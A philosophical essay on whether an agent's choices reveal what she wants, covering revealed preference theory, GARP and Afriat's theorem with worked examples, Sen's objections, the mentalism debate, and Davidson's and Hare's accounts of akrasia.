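# Revealed preference, felt desire and akrasia: can behaviour show what an agent wants?

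## The question and the terms it needs

An observer can try to find out what a person wants by watching what she does, asking what she thinks best, or asking how she feels. Economists have mostly relied on behaviour. Under their notion of revealed preference, they ascribe preferences to an agent solely from what she chooses when other options are available. This appeals to them because anyone can check a choice, while only the person who has a feeling has access to it. Philosophers since Plato and Aristotle have worried about cases that seem to break the link between choosing and wanting. The best known is akrasia, which is free, intentional action against one's own present judgement of what would be best. Psychologists have added cases of people who crave things they do not enjoy. Researchers in all three fields still disagree about whether a behavioural definition of wanting can account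 for these cases.

In January, Ana buys a year's gym membership. Every evening after work she thinks about going and concludes that, all things considered, it would be best. But she feels like staying in, and she stays in. Nothing prevents her from going. The gym is open and ten minutes away, she is well, and she knows all of this. What does Ana want?

If choices are the evidence, her evenings suggest that she prefers the sofa, since she could have gone on any of them and didn't. But she also chose to buy the membership, which wasn't cheap, and it is hard to see why somebody who simply preferred the sofa would have done that. So even an observer who goes by choices alone has to explain why she made both. Economists have models that derive both choices from a single set of numbers, but these models need some special assumptions about time.

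Her felt desire, meaning a want as she experiences it, is to stay in. Felt desire and choice agree on most evenings, but they are distinct, because she might go to the gym one evening while feeling as disinclined as ever. Her better judgement, meaning her own verdict, correct or not, on which option is best overall, favours the gym every time.

Ana could naturally say both "I want to go" and "I want to stay in" on the same evening without lying. The philosopher Gary Watson offered a reason for this in "Free Agency". According to Shiono's *What Is It to Be Irrational?* (2008), Watson's idea is that wanting something has two aspects, evaluating it as good and being motivated to pursue it. Ana evaluates one option as good but is motivated to pursue the other. Watson also distinguished satisfying a desire from getting rid of it, and it isn't obvious whether an evening on the sofa satisfies her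 desire or gets rid of it.

Some people think there is no real puzzle. A commenter under the forum post *You’re allowed to say “X is the action I would want to take, but I wouldn’t be able to”* holds that people procrastinate because they sincerely want to. Procrastination is pleasant, and people who enjoy it enough may find it worth a large sacrifice. On this view, procrastinators who say they "want" to stop, like smokers who say they want to quit, are performing a ritual to protect their reputation. There is surely something in this, since most of us know somebody who talks about exercising but rarely does it. But Ana reaches her verdict alone in her flat, and she has paid for a year's membership. The commenter's side can answer that she is putting on the show for herself, or that the membership card is also a signal. Perhaps so, but the view then depends on a guess about her motives, and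 her behaviour alone no longer supports it.

The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, gives a milder version of the same contrast. A man keeps talking about his love of classical music, but his Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift over the past year. Economists would trust the listening record, and so would many psychologists, whom behaviourism taught to watch what people do and distrust what they say. Stafford sees some truth in that, but objects that choices always mix desire with circumstance. He retells an anecdote in which an economist and a friend pass a sports car dealership. The friend says he would like one of those cars, and the economist tells him he wouldn't, because if he wanted one he would have bought it. Everybody knows the friend meant that he would like the car if he had the money. This is why it matters that Ana's gym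 is open and close by. If it shut before she finished work, an observer could learn almost nothing about her from her evenings at home.

### A forum exchange about "wanting"

A comment exchange on the internet forum LessWrong raises the question concisely, under a 2014 post titled *Confused as to usefulness of 'consciousness' as a concept*. The post suggests that "consciousness" may be a shorthand that people mistake for a cause, much as they come to believe that intelligence makes a person succeed, when "intelligent" only summarises her successes in various situations. The comments then moved on to whether a chicken wants not to be killed.

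One commenter argued that every living thing, including plants, wants not to be killed, because it behaves in ways that avoid death. The commenter asked how anyone could define or measure wanting "except behavioristically". An opponent claimed to know their own wants by introspection, mostly without consulting their behaviour. One reply was that human introspection errs in predictable ways, so anyone that sure of their own wants is probably overconfident. The opponent answered that if what people do always outranks what they report, we'll conclude that apples want to fall from trees.

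Each side easily found a weakness in the other's position. The apple example is a fair challenge to the view that all regular behaviour is wanting, but it doesn't apply to the view that only agents that choose among options can want things. The unreliability of introspection is a reason to doubt some of what people report about themselves, but it doesn't follow that the reports are about nothing.

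The next comment bears on Ana. Its writer suspected that the behavioural side was relying on a revealed-preference framework, doubted that such a framework fully captures wanting, and asked whether it could handle akrasia and irrationality. Read narrowly, that question now has a partial answer. *Akrasia, instincts and revealed preferences*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, extends the standard economic theory of choice to cover akratic choice, though only one form of it, and characterises that form entirely in terms of observable choice. So, given the right theory, choice data can provide some evidence of akrasia. The result leaves open whether a pattern in someone's choices is what we mean when we say that she wants something.

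The person who replied on the forum thought instead that "wanting" is a poor category, rather like "consciousness", and that it is better to avoid the word unless its meaning is clear. "I want ice cream now" is clear enough, because it describes the speaker's present thoughts and desires and gives some information about what she will probably do. In other cases, the writer preferred to speak of goal-directed behaviour, or its absence, which they considered a much clearer concept.

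Ana's "I want to stay in tonight" passes the ice cream test, but the disputed claim, "Ana wants to get fit", does not. It's not clear how much the change of vocabulary helps here. The writer conceded that humans rarely have clear goals, and an observer who asks whether Ana's behaviour is directed at getting fit still has the same conflicting evidence, a membership card and a long run of evenings at home.

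Another participant saw a trade-off in this between precision and relevance. A goal that nobody has explicitly formulated may still influence behaviour, but only in some contexts, and perhaps only in hypothetical ones, such as the situations philosophers imagine to draw out a person's idealised values. The participant thought such goals normatively important even though they are hard to state or observe. Suppose Ana would go to the gym whenever a friend was waiting for her there, but no friend has ever waited. No record of her evenings would then show this disposition. Whether it amounts to a goal is a hard question, which the participant did not try to settle. The comment does shift the discussion from Ana's past behaviour to what she would do, and then to what matters to her.

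### Preference, utility function and policy

A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another. Ana prefers apples to bananas if she ranks apples above bananas. Theorists disagree about whether this ranking is a state of mind that helps produce her choices or only a pattern in those choices.

Whether preferences are states of mind or patterns of choice matters when an agent is mistaken about her options. *Objects of revealed preference*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discusses this problem, which Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, has pressed. A person who prefers an apple to a banana may choose the banana because she falsely believes that the apple is made of wax. If preferences are states of mind, she still prefers the apple, but if they are patterns of choice, she has just revealed a preference for the banana. An observer can avoid that second conclusion by describing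 the options as she saw them, a banana and a lump of wax, but this requires knowing what she believed. Hausman concludes that an agent's choices always depend on her beliefs about her options as well as on her preferences.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each option so that the option she ranks higher gets the higher number. Say Ana ranks an apple above a banana and a banana above a pear. Then the numbers 3, 2 and 1 will do, and so will 100, 7 and 0. In symbols, a function *u* represents her preferences when

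*u*(x) > *u*(y) exactly when she prefers x to y.

Used in this way the numbers carry the order and nothing else. A 3 for the apple and a 1 for the pear do not mean that she likes apples three times as much, or that she gets any particular amount of pleasure from either. (Theories of choice under risk, or over time, ask more of the numbers, and there the gaps between them start to matter.)

Some sets of preferences can't be represented by a utility function. Suppose Ana would take an apple over a banana, a banana over a pear, and a pear over an apple. A utility function would have to assign numbers such that *u*(apple) > *u*(banana) > *u*(pear) > *u*(apple), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. So anyone who speaks of "Ana's utility function" has already assumed that her preferences are consistent, which is part of what we want to find out.

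A *policy* is a description of what an agent does in every situation it could meet. Part of Ana's policy might be to stay in after work when nobody is waiting for her, and to go to the gym when a friend is waiting there. The full policy includes situations that never arise, so even a very long record of her behaviour is a sample from it. A policy also doesn't include what the agent wants. Two people could have the same policy about the gym, one because she loves her sofa and the other because she dreads the changing room.

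### Three uses of "what she wants"

People ask what Ana wants for different reasons, and an answer that is good enough for one of them can be useless for another.

The gym owner wants to predict whether she will come, and her attendance record is nearly all he needs. After a hundred evenings without a visit, he can expect no visit tomorrow, and learning that she thinks she ought to come would add little. The record falls short only when conditions change. If he opens a branch on the ground floor of her building, he can't predict from the record alone whether she will use it, because it covers no such situation. The forum post *conditional revealed preference* treats a person's "real preferences" as a working part of a larger model of her, which supports reasoning about situations unlike those she has been in. That seems right, and it means that predicting what she will do in unfamiliar conditions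 already requires some account of why she does what she does.

Her sister wants an explanation of why Ana pays for a gym that she never visits. The attendance record can't provide one, because it is what needs explaining. Ana's judgement helps to account for the membership, and her desire to stay on the sofa helps to account for the evenings she doesn't go. An explanation also has to separate cases that look alike from outside. Stafford retells an example that the writer Tom Slee adapted from the economist George Akerlof. A buyer would pay $14,000 for a sound used car and $10,000 for one with hidden defects, but she cannot tell them apart. Owners of sound cars will not sell for less than $14,000. If she thinks the odds are even, she might offer $12,000, but at that price only the owners of defective cars will sell. Knowing this, she offers $10,000 and gets a defective car that she did not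 want.

Neither the buyer nor Ana gets what she would call her real preference. The buyer acts on her better judgement throughout, but the market keeps the sound car from her, whereas Ana could have the evening she judges best just by getting up. A list of their choices would not show this difference.

Ana's doctor wants to know what would be good for her, which is the most demanding use. In *Anti-preferences*, the legal scholar Roy Kreitner separates choices, preferences and welfare, with a gap between choices and preferences and another between preferences and welfare. He argues that satisfying people's preferences is a workable guide to what should be done where both gaps can be bridged, and he would otherwise treat the guide with extreme caution or drop it. Ana's case is already difficult at the first gap, because her evenings and her gym membership suggest different preferences. Even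 if we rely on her better judgement and decide that she prefers the gym, that judgement could be wrong. Perhaps she works long shifts and needs sleep in the evening, and she got the idea that she ought to exercise from a magazine. Many philosophers would now ask what she would want if she were fully informed, which is yet another kind of preference.

People arguing about revealed preference often confuse these uses. Showing that Ana's past choices predict her next ones does not show that they explain her, still less that she is better off at home. The gym's owner also has no reason to change his forecast just because her choices are a bad guide to her welfare.

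## Revealed preference: wants read off from choices

In the 1930s economists usually explained purchases by supposing that a shopper ranks everything she could buy and takes the highest-ranked thing she can afford. The economist Paul Samuelson thought this ranking was a poor foundation for economics because nobody could observe it, and in 1938 he proposed to do without it. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024), he wanted to remove utility and preference from economics altogether and derive the known results about demand from restrictions on observable choice.

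Economists now call his restriction the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. If a shopper buys basket x when she could have afforded basket y, then x is *revealed preferred* to y. Under the weak axiom, someone who has revealed a preference for x over a different basket y never reveals one for y over x.

This catches only direct reversals. A shopper could reveal a preference for x over y on Monday, for y over z on Tuesday and for z over x on Wednesday without directly reversing any of these preferences. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed the *strong axiom*, which forbids such circles of any length. He showed that a shopper who satisfies it buys exactly what someone maximising a utility function would buy, so the economists who had set out to abolish utility now had a method for constructing utility functions. Samuelson had written in 1938 that he couldn't see why the part his own axiom missed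 was important. According to Beck, after Houthakker's result he said he had always wanted a theory with all the implications of utility theory but a firmer basis in evidence.

Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed that the observer knows what the shopper would buy at every combination of prices and income. In practice, researchers have only a limited record of purchases. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, credit Sydney Afriat with adapting the theory to such records in a 1967 paper.

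### Afriat's theorem

Write *x*₁ for the basket the shopper buys on the first occasion and *p*₁ for the prices she faces then, and so on for later occasions. The cost of a basket *y* at those prices, *p*₁·*y*, is each price times each quantity, added up. Now define two relations:

*x*₁ R *y* when *y* would have cost no more than *x*₁ at prices *p*₁;

*x*₁ P *y* when *y* would have cost strictly less.

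The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out *x*ₖ P *x*₁ whenever *x*₁ R *x*₂ R … R *x*ₖ. It is slightly weaker than the strong axiom because it allows cycles in which every comparison is a tie.

Without some assumption about the shopper, the claim that she maximises utility rules nothing out. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that a constant utility function, which represents someone who doesn't care what she gets, fits every possible set of purchases. Afriat's theorem therefore concerns shoppers who are never fully satisfied, meaning that very close to any basket there is another they would like better. If such a shopper passes over a cheaper basket, she must strictly prefer the one she bought, since she could have afforded something better than the cheaper one.

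For any finite set of purchases, the following conditions are equivalent:

- Some never-satisfied preference ranking makes every purchase a best affordable one.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers *u*ₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one pair for each purchase, such that *u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ·(*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ) for every two purchases *s* and *t*.
- Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function makes every purchase a best affordable one. (Concave means, roughly, that more of the same adds less and less.)

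It is easy to see why a utility maximiser can't violate GARP. Each R in the chain requires that the left-hand basket have at least as much utility as the right-hand one, and the closing P requires strictly more, so a forbidden chain would make the utility of *x*₁ greater than itself. The surprising half is the converse. Any set of receipts without a forbidden chain fits a well-behaved utility function, and the numbers in the third condition are the materials for building it. One can think of *u*ₜ as the utility of purchase *t* and of λₜ as what a little more money would have been worth to the shopper at the time. The function is then

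*U*(*x*) = the smallest, over all purchases *t*, of *u*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ·(*x* − *x*ₜ).

Suppose that on Monday apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and a shopper with 10 to spend buys 6 apples and 2 pears. On Tuesday the prices swap and she buys 2 apples and 6 pears. Each basket would have cost 14 on the other day, which she couldn't afford, so there is no conflict. Setting both *u*'s to 0 and both λ's to 1 gives, for *a* apples and *b* pears,

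*U*(*a*, *b*) = the smaller of *a* + 2*b* − 10 and 2*a* + *b* − 10.

Both purchases score 0, and nothing she could have afforded on either day scores higher. The function also predicts that if both fruits cost 1 tomorrow and she has 8 to spend, she will buy 4 of each, where *U* is highest. Setting Tuesday's *u* to 1 gives a new function that fits her two purchases just as well. But the new function ranks Tuesday's basket above Monday's, while the old one ranked them equally, and it predicts that she will buy 3.5 apples and 4.5 pears tomorrow.

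So an economist who uses this shopper's receipts to attribute a utility function to her claims that her purchases fit a certain ranking, and may also predict that her next ones will. He doesn't claim that she has done any calculation, that she enjoys pears, or even that this ranking is the only one that fits. The ranking also doesn't explain why she chose what she did. *Private and Public Preferences*, a 1990 article in *Economics and Philosophy*, gives the example of a man who joins a riot against the government. His action reveals a preference in the trivial sense that he would rather riot than not, but it doesn't follow that he wants a change of government. He may just think it dangerous to be seen standing on the sidelines.

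### Two purchases that conflict

Now take a different shopper who faces the same prices and has the same 10 to spend. At prices (1, 2) she buys (2, 4), that is, 2 apples and 4 pears. At prices (2, 1) she buys (4, 2).

| Prices | She buys | It costs | The other basket would have cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

Each day she bought one basket when the basket she bought on the other day would have cost less. This violates both the weak axiom and GARP, so no utility function that increases with the amount of fruit can fit both purchases.

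GARP is all or nothing, so it doesn't measure how serious this lapse is. Dziewulski and colleagues note that real purchase data violate it very often. Afriat proposed grading violations with what economists call the *efficiency index*. For a number *e* between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as revealed preferred to another basket only if that basket would have cost at most *e* times what the shopper spent. Lowering *e* discards the comparisons in which the two costs are closest. The index is the highest *e* at which the purchases satisfy GARP (strictly, the upper limit of such values). Here, each comparison is between the other basket's cost, 8, and *e* times the amount spent, 10*e*. When *e* is above 0.8, both baskets still count as strictly cheaper, so the conflict remains. At exactly 0.8, each comparison is a tie, which GARP allows, so the index is 0.8.

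Demuynck and Hjertstrand interpret the missing 0.2 as waste. On the first day the shopper paid 10 for a basket when, judging by her choice on the second day, she could have bought a better one for 8. They also describe a measure of how much a trader could gain by exploiting her choices. On each day, the trader could give her the basket she "prefers" in exchange for the more expensive one she bought, and make 2. That is 4 in total, or 0.2 of the 20 she spent. The two measures match here but can differ on larger data sets.

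Neither number does much to explain what went wrong. She would have the same index of 0.8 if she had miscounted her change, bought for her children on one of the days, or changed her mind about pears. Dziewulski and colleagues mention another interpretation, that a low index reflects a limited ability to tell similar baskets apart.

A perfect score can also be easy to get. If her income rises so fast that each year's budget covers anything she could have bought the year before, with money to spare, she will satisfy GARP whatever she buys, as long as she spends her whole budget each year. A random shopper would pass too, so her score is no evidence of how she chooses. Researchers therefore usually report a test's *power*, the chance that somebody buying at random on the same budgets would fail it.

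### The extra drink

Ben takes £20 to the pub every night. After two drinks he concludes it would be best to go home, then freely orders a third. Drinks cost £4 on some nights and £6 on others, but he always has three, so he leaves with either £8 or £2.

He acts against his own better judgement every night of the week, yet his choices satisfy every axiom so far. On a cheap night he could have had three drinks and £2 left over, but he chose three drinks and £8. On an expensive night he couldn't afford three drinks and £8, so he never reveals the opposite preference. By Afriat's theorem, a well-behaved utility function fits his choices perfectly, and his efficiency index is 1.

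The axioms concern whether Ben's choices are consistent with one another, while akrasia is a mismatch between a choice and a judgement. His judgement could also be consistent, with its own utility function that ranks two drinks above three at either price, but he never acts on it, so it doesn't show up in his choices. Tom, at the next table, also has three drinks every night but thinks three is exactly right, and an economist who had only the two men's receipts couldn't tell them apart.

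The shopper with the fruit has the opposite profile. She violates the weak axiom, but nothing in the story suggests that she acted against her judgement on either day. She may have thought each basket the best one when she bought it. Consistent choices, then, don't rule out akrasia, and inconsistent ones don't establish it. (The philosopher R. M. Hare held something similar to revealed preference about moral principles, that the surest way to find out which ones a person holds is to study what she does, and Ben is awkward for that view as well.)

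A defender of revealed preference can ask for more data. Perhaps Ben sometimes leaves half his money at home on purpose, and Tom never does. Some economists have built theories on such differences in behaviour, but the axioms alone don't make this one evidence of akrasia. Ben might be worried about pickpockets. To read the habit as a defence against the third drink, an observer has to assume something about why Ben does it, just as Ana's gym membership counted against her evenings on the sofa only if we assumed something about why she bought it.

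### Sen on menus and manners

Ben's case shows that people can choose consistently and still go wrong by their own standards. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen also criticised revealed preference, using cases where people have good reasons to choose in ways that look inconsistent.

In one of Sen's cases, a dinner guest would like an apple but takes nothing because only one is left in the bowl. If there had been two, she would have taken one. Adding a second apple reverses her choice between an apple and nothing, although both options were already available, and the weak axiom forbids this. Her choices differ because she thinks it rude to take the last apple, not because she has changed her mind or been weak-willed. In another case, a man would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but goes home when offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the offer of cocaine has taught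 him something about his host.

The usual reply is to redescribe the options. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple when another remains" are different things to do, and once we list them separately the guest is consistent. This seems right about the guest, but redescription needs some limit, because with enough of it nobody is ever inconsistent. The fruit shopper would also count as consistent if we treated Monday's pears and Tuesday's pears as different goods. We give taking the last apple its own description because we understand why somebody would care about it, and we didn't get that understanding from a list of the guest's choices.

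Sen also objected that the weak axiom has trouble with indifference. Someone who doesn't care whether she has tea or coffee may pick tea today and coffee tomorrow from the same menu, which is inconsistent under Samuelson's original wording. *Is The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference Falsifiable?*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, examines the standard textbook repair, which is to count as chosen everything she *might* choose from a menu. This makes her choices consistent, but an observer can then hardly ever show that anyone has violated the axiom. Even if she has had tea a thousand times, she might have coffee next time, so the observer can never be certain that coffee isn't among the things she might choose.

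Afriat's version uses prices to rule out indifference when a shopper passes over a strictly cheaper basket. If the shopper is never fully satisfied, they must prefer the basket they bought. This method doesn't work where there are no prices, as when a guest chooses from a fruit bowl.

### A method, a claim about evidence, a claim about preferences

Ben's case is no objection to the method described so far. A brewery could fit a utility function to his receipts and probably predict well how much he will drink if the price rises to £5. Beck separates this method, or research programme, from two further theses that go under the same name. The first, about evidence, is that economists should consider only what people choose, and ignore what they say and what psychologists or neuroscientists find out about them. The second, about what preferences are, is that "Ben prefers three drinks to two"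 is just a short way of describing a pattern in his choices, and doesn't describe any further state of mind.

The last thesis is a form of behaviourism, but a narrow one, limited to the word "preference" as economists use it. An economist who accepts it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and mean something about her state of mind. She can also agree that Ben wants to go home after two drinks, in the ordinary sense of "wants". Someone who concludes that Ben *really* wants the third drink because his choices reveal a preference for it has moved from the technical sense to the ordinary one, and Afriat's theorem does not support that step.

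The best-known defence of keeping psychology out of economics is "The Case for Mindless Economics" by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who elsewhere devised a model of temptation based on choices between menus. A commentator at Econlib (2006) identifies their strongest argument as the claim that findings about one subject can't contradict findings about another, so a brain scan can't refute an economic model that is only about choices. The commentator finds this sensible as far as it goes, but objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to settling the matter by defining economics in a way that suits them.

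Suppose a scan showed that Ben craves the third drink but gets little pleasure from it. This wouldn't contradict a model that correctly predicts that he will order it, but for the same reason the model can't contradict the scan, or Ben's own report that he thinks he should have gone home. Economists who defend their models against psychological evidence in this way therefore can't say whether he is akratic.

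A more modest case for leaving psychology out rests on how varied choices are. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, observes that people choose sometimes from habit or impulse and sometimes after long deliberation, and that researchers have also successfully applied the theory of choice to rats and pigeons. A single formal theory can cover all these choices if they are consistent and the theory assumes nothing about what goes on inside the chooser. This is a sensible reason to treat the mind as a black box for some purposes. It also explains why Ben and Tom look alike, since a theory designed to apply equally to the impulsive and the deliberate can't be expected to tell them apart.

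### The argument from belief

One of the two standard objections to the behaviourist thesis is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, as in the case of the apple mistaken for wax. Beck illustrates this objection with an example from Thoma, in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. If his choice simply is his preference, we should expect him to have another.

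The problem is hard to see in consumer theory, which assumes that shoppers know what they are buying. It is easier to see in other parts of economics, where models use one function for what an agent values and another for how likely she thinks things are. Game theory adds a complication. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, and economists explain the betrayals by how each player ranks the four possible outcomes. But neither player can choose an outcome, since it takes both of them to produce one, so it is hard to interpret these rankings as patterns of choices.

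A behaviourist might reply that beliefs are part of the circumstances of choice, so to prefer avocado to wasabi is to choose avocado when one knows which is which. According to Beck, the philosopher of economics Francesco Guala rejects this reply because it brings back the psychological concepts that behaviourists wanted to eliminate. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, thinks the behaviourist has to concede less than that. She accepts what she calls a limited mentalism about options, on which we describe Sam's options as he saw them but still treat preference as choice among them, without any claim about what moves him.

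As Beck reports it, Thoma's rule for how much detail to include in descriptions of options is to include a feature whenever the agent would choose differently depending on whether she believed it was present. Beck replies that this reintroduces motives. The obvious reason a feature would change someone's choice is that she cares about it, so on his view the rule amounts to including whatever the agent's preferences are sensitive to.

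This reply seems too quick. We can discover that a feature affects someone's choices without having any view about why. If the dinner guest takes an apple when there are two but leaves it when there is one, we learn that the number matters to her, and her reason could be politeness or superstition. The claim about evidence has a more serious problem. Observers can't infer Sam's beliefs from his choices unless they already know his preferences. He may think the paste is avocado, or he may know it is wasabi and love it. To tell which, they need other evidence, such as his answer when asked or the look on his face. So even if Thoma can maintain that preferences are patterns of choice, she can't maintain that choices are the only evidence for them.

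### The argument from causality

The other standard objection is that a choice can't explain itself. We say that someone ordered the falafel because she prefers vegetarian food. If her preference consists only of choices like this one, we are saying that she ordered it because she ordered it. Yet economists cite preferences to explain what people do, and they seem to mean that preferences cause behaviour.

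Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers the objection by rejecting the idea of explanation behind it. On her account, we can explain something by showing that it belongs to a pattern that covers many cases. Thoma finds the same idea in the economist Ian Little, who compared this kind of explanation to a map in 1949. A map of England is made only from England's terrain, but it does explain the terrain in a way, because it shows how each part fits with the rest. In this sense, "Ben prefers three drinks" explains tonight's third drink by showing how it fits with what he does on other nights.

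That is a thin explanation, especially in cases of akrasia. Someone who asks why Ben had the third drink when he thought he should leave already knows that he usually has it, so citing the pattern doesn't answer her question. She wants to know what made him order it, and whether the same thing makes Tom order his.

Other defenders try to keep causal explanations. On a popular account of causation, one thing causes another if changing the first, and nothing else, would change the second. Choices can be causes in this sense, as when a decision to turn on the gas leads someone to light a match. Beck argues that this doesn't help the behaviourist. Imagine a woman who chooses coffee over tea, and who would also choose a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea. If we could make her hand pick up the tea while leaving everything else about her as it was, we would have no reason to expect her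 to switch to the coin toss for tea. The two choices go together because something in her produces both, and we would have to change that to change them together.

The behaviourist can fall back on causal claims about circumstances, such as that someone picks coffee in certain conditions and would pick something else if we changed them. Beck grants that such claims are true and often useful. But in many cases economists care about, the relevant conditions include what people expect of each other. Some people, for example, follow a social norm only when they think others follow it too. A behaviourist who counts these expectations as circumstances is again using people's minds to explain their behaviour.

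### The functionalist answer

Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend *mentalism*, the view that preferences are not patterns of choice but real states of people that we can't observe directly, much as physicists think of electrons. In their *functionalist* version, a state is a preference because of what causes it and what it causes, regardless of what it is made of. A functionalist can therefore ignore the brain's wiring nearly as much as a behaviourist can, which removes much of the advantage that Thoma sees in treating the mind as a black box.

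Thoma replies to this in *Folk Psychology*. She drinks coffee on most mornings but tea before an important meeting, to keep her nerves down. A consistent model of her choices needs very detailed options, such as coffee on a day with no meeting, when there is enough milk, and so on. The desires we ordinarily cite to explain behaviour are much coarser, such as liking the taste of coffee or wanting to be calm. On a normal morning she reaches for the coffee, and it is implausible that she has also formed an attitude to coffee on days without meetings. She concludes that the preferences in the model aren't the desires that motivate her, and that it is better to treat them as descriptions of what she chooses.

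Beck thinks a functionalist can identify a person's preference with the whole mechanism that leads her to choose tea over coffee when a meeting looms, whether or not she is aware of it. He imagines that we observe her only on days without meetings. "Coffee always beats tea" then fits everything she has done, but it would be false of the mechanism. This is a good argument against anyone who identifies preferences with choices actually made. It has less force against Thoma, who also counts the choices an agent *would* make, since these include choosing tea before a meeting.

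Clarke (2020), in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, doubts that there is a sharp line between the two sides. His example is Eve, who has utility 100 for hearing an Aerosmith song and 80 for hearing a Beyoncé song, and who thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the top card of a deck is a diamond. A bet that brings Beyoncé if the card is a diamond and Aerosmith otherwise has an expected utility of 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 100 = 95. The reverse bet has an expected utility of 85. So from any menu she will choose whichever available option comes first in this order: Aerosmith for certain, the first bet, the reverse bet, Beyoncé for certain.

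A behaviourist stops at that list of predictions. A functionalist adds that states inside Eve play the roles of utility and probability. Clarke argues that this adds almost nothing if all we specify about these states is that her circumstances produce them and they produce her choices. We can then group whatever happens in her head between circumstances and choice under the label "utility 100", and the hypothesis will be true. Functionalists can prevent this by restricting what counts as a genuine state, but then they are making risky claims about how the brain is organised, which they had hoped to avoid.

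Clarke's argument applies only to states defined by that short path from circumstances to choice. He notes that one could also require a state to have other effects. For example, it might count as Eve's utility for Aerosmith only if it also makes her disappointed when she expects the song and doesn't hear it. He leaves open whether economists should care about such effects, but they are most of the evidence for akrasia, because they are how Ben differs from Tom. Ben winces when the third drink arrives, tells his sister he should have left, and resolves to do better tomorrow.

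Even so, mentalism doesn't automatically allow that Ben chose against his preference. Daniel Hausman, whose objection to behaviourism appeared in the previous section, takes a preference to be a total evaluation, a ranking based on every consideration the agent finds relevant. As Beck notes, nobody on this view chooses against her preferences, provided her beliefs are true. If the pull of the third drink is one of the considerations, Ben prefers the drink, and his verdict that he should go home has to be something other than his preference. If the verdict is his preference, he chose against it. Mentalism treats preferences as mental states but leaves open which mental states they are.

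## Akrasia: acting against one's own better judgement

Ben thought it would be best to go home, and nothing stopped him, but he ordered a third drink. Whether he chose against his preference depends on how a person's judgement about what is best relates to what they want. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the standard statement of this problem in 1970. He defined acting akratically as doing one thing intentionally while believing that you could do something else instead and judging that the other thing would be better, all things considered.

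A choice is akratic only if it goes against the agent's judgement of what is best all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) compares three people. Julie chooses an option that she knows is more expensive than the alternative, and Jimmy chooses one that he thinks is less healthy. Neither choice is puzzling, since each of them presumably thought that other merits made up for the drawback. But Joseph does one thing while convinced that another is better overall, and people start to suspect that he didn't really think so or that he couldn't help himself.

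Akrasia needn't involve giving in to pleasure or doing something immoral. In an example of Davidson's, a man has just relaxed in bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, and getting up might spoil his sleep, so he concludes that he would do better to stay where he is. Then he gets up and brushes them anyway, because he can't shake the feeling that he ought to. His sense of duty leads him to act against his better judgement, as drink does for Ben.

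### Three claims that seem to conflict

Davidson found each of the following claims persuasive:

- **P1.** Someone who wants to do *a* more than *b*, and thinks she is free to do either, will intentionally do *a* if she intentionally does one of them.
- **P2.** Someone who judges that doing *a* would be better than doing *b* wants to do *a* more than *b*.
- **P3.** There are akratic actions.

"Wants" has to be read broadly here. P2 would be obviously false if it were about felt desire, since plenty of people go to the dentist without feeling any desire to go. On the broad reading, P1 and P2 look like truisms. People go after what they want most, and it would be strange if judging an action to be best had no effect on how much one wanted to do it.

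Ben judges that going home would be better than staying, so by P2 he wants to go home more than he wants to stay. He also thinks he is free to do either, so by P1 he goes home if he intentionally does one of the two. But every night he stays, and he does so intentionally. P1 and P2 together seem to imply that nobody ever acts as Ben does, which contradicts P3.

### Hare's argument that it never happens

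Plato's Socrates denied P3. In the *Protagoras* he claims that nobody who believes a better course is open to him will carry on with the one he is following. R. M. Hare reached nearly the same conclusion in 1952 from a theory about what words like "ought" and "good" are for. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. The function of a judgement such as "I ought to go home" is to guide conduct.
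2. To guide conduct, a judgement must logically imply an answer when someone asks "What shall I do?"
3. No description of the facts answers that question. Only a command to oneself does, such as "Let me go home."
4. So "I ought to go home" entails "Let me go home", and anyone who sincerely accepts the judgement also accepts the command.
5. To accept a command to oneself sincerely is to carry it out, provided that the time has come and one is physically and psychologically able to.

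It follows, on Hare's view, that if Ben could have gone home and didn't, he didn't really think he ought to. Hare takes this to be a logical guarantee, which is stronger than saying that actions are good evidence of what people think they ought to do. Behaviourists likewise treat the link between choice and preference as logical.

Hare knew that people appear to act against their judgement, and he explained this in two main ways, though his later books draw finer distinctions. Some of these people are unable to do what they think they ought to. His example is Medea, whom he takes to be literally helpless against her passions. Others use "ought" in what he called an inverted-commas sense. When such a person says that he ought to go home, he means only that most people, or the people whose opinions count, would say so, and he hasn't made that judgement himself.

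Both sorts of people exist, but Ben doesn't seem to be either. J. L. Austin, a philosopher at Oxford, described the kind of case that Hare leaves out. At a formal college dinner, an ice-cream dessert is cut into exactly one segment per diner, and Austin is tempted to take two, and does. He doesn't lose control of himself or wolf the ice cream down. People often give in to temptation, he says, "with calm and even with finesse". He also need not be paying lip service to other people's standards, since he might sincerely think that taking two is greedy. Treating every such person as a Medea would also excuse too many of them. *Making Sense of Akrasia* quotes the philosopher John Doris's remark that "millions of betrayed spouses can't be wrong".

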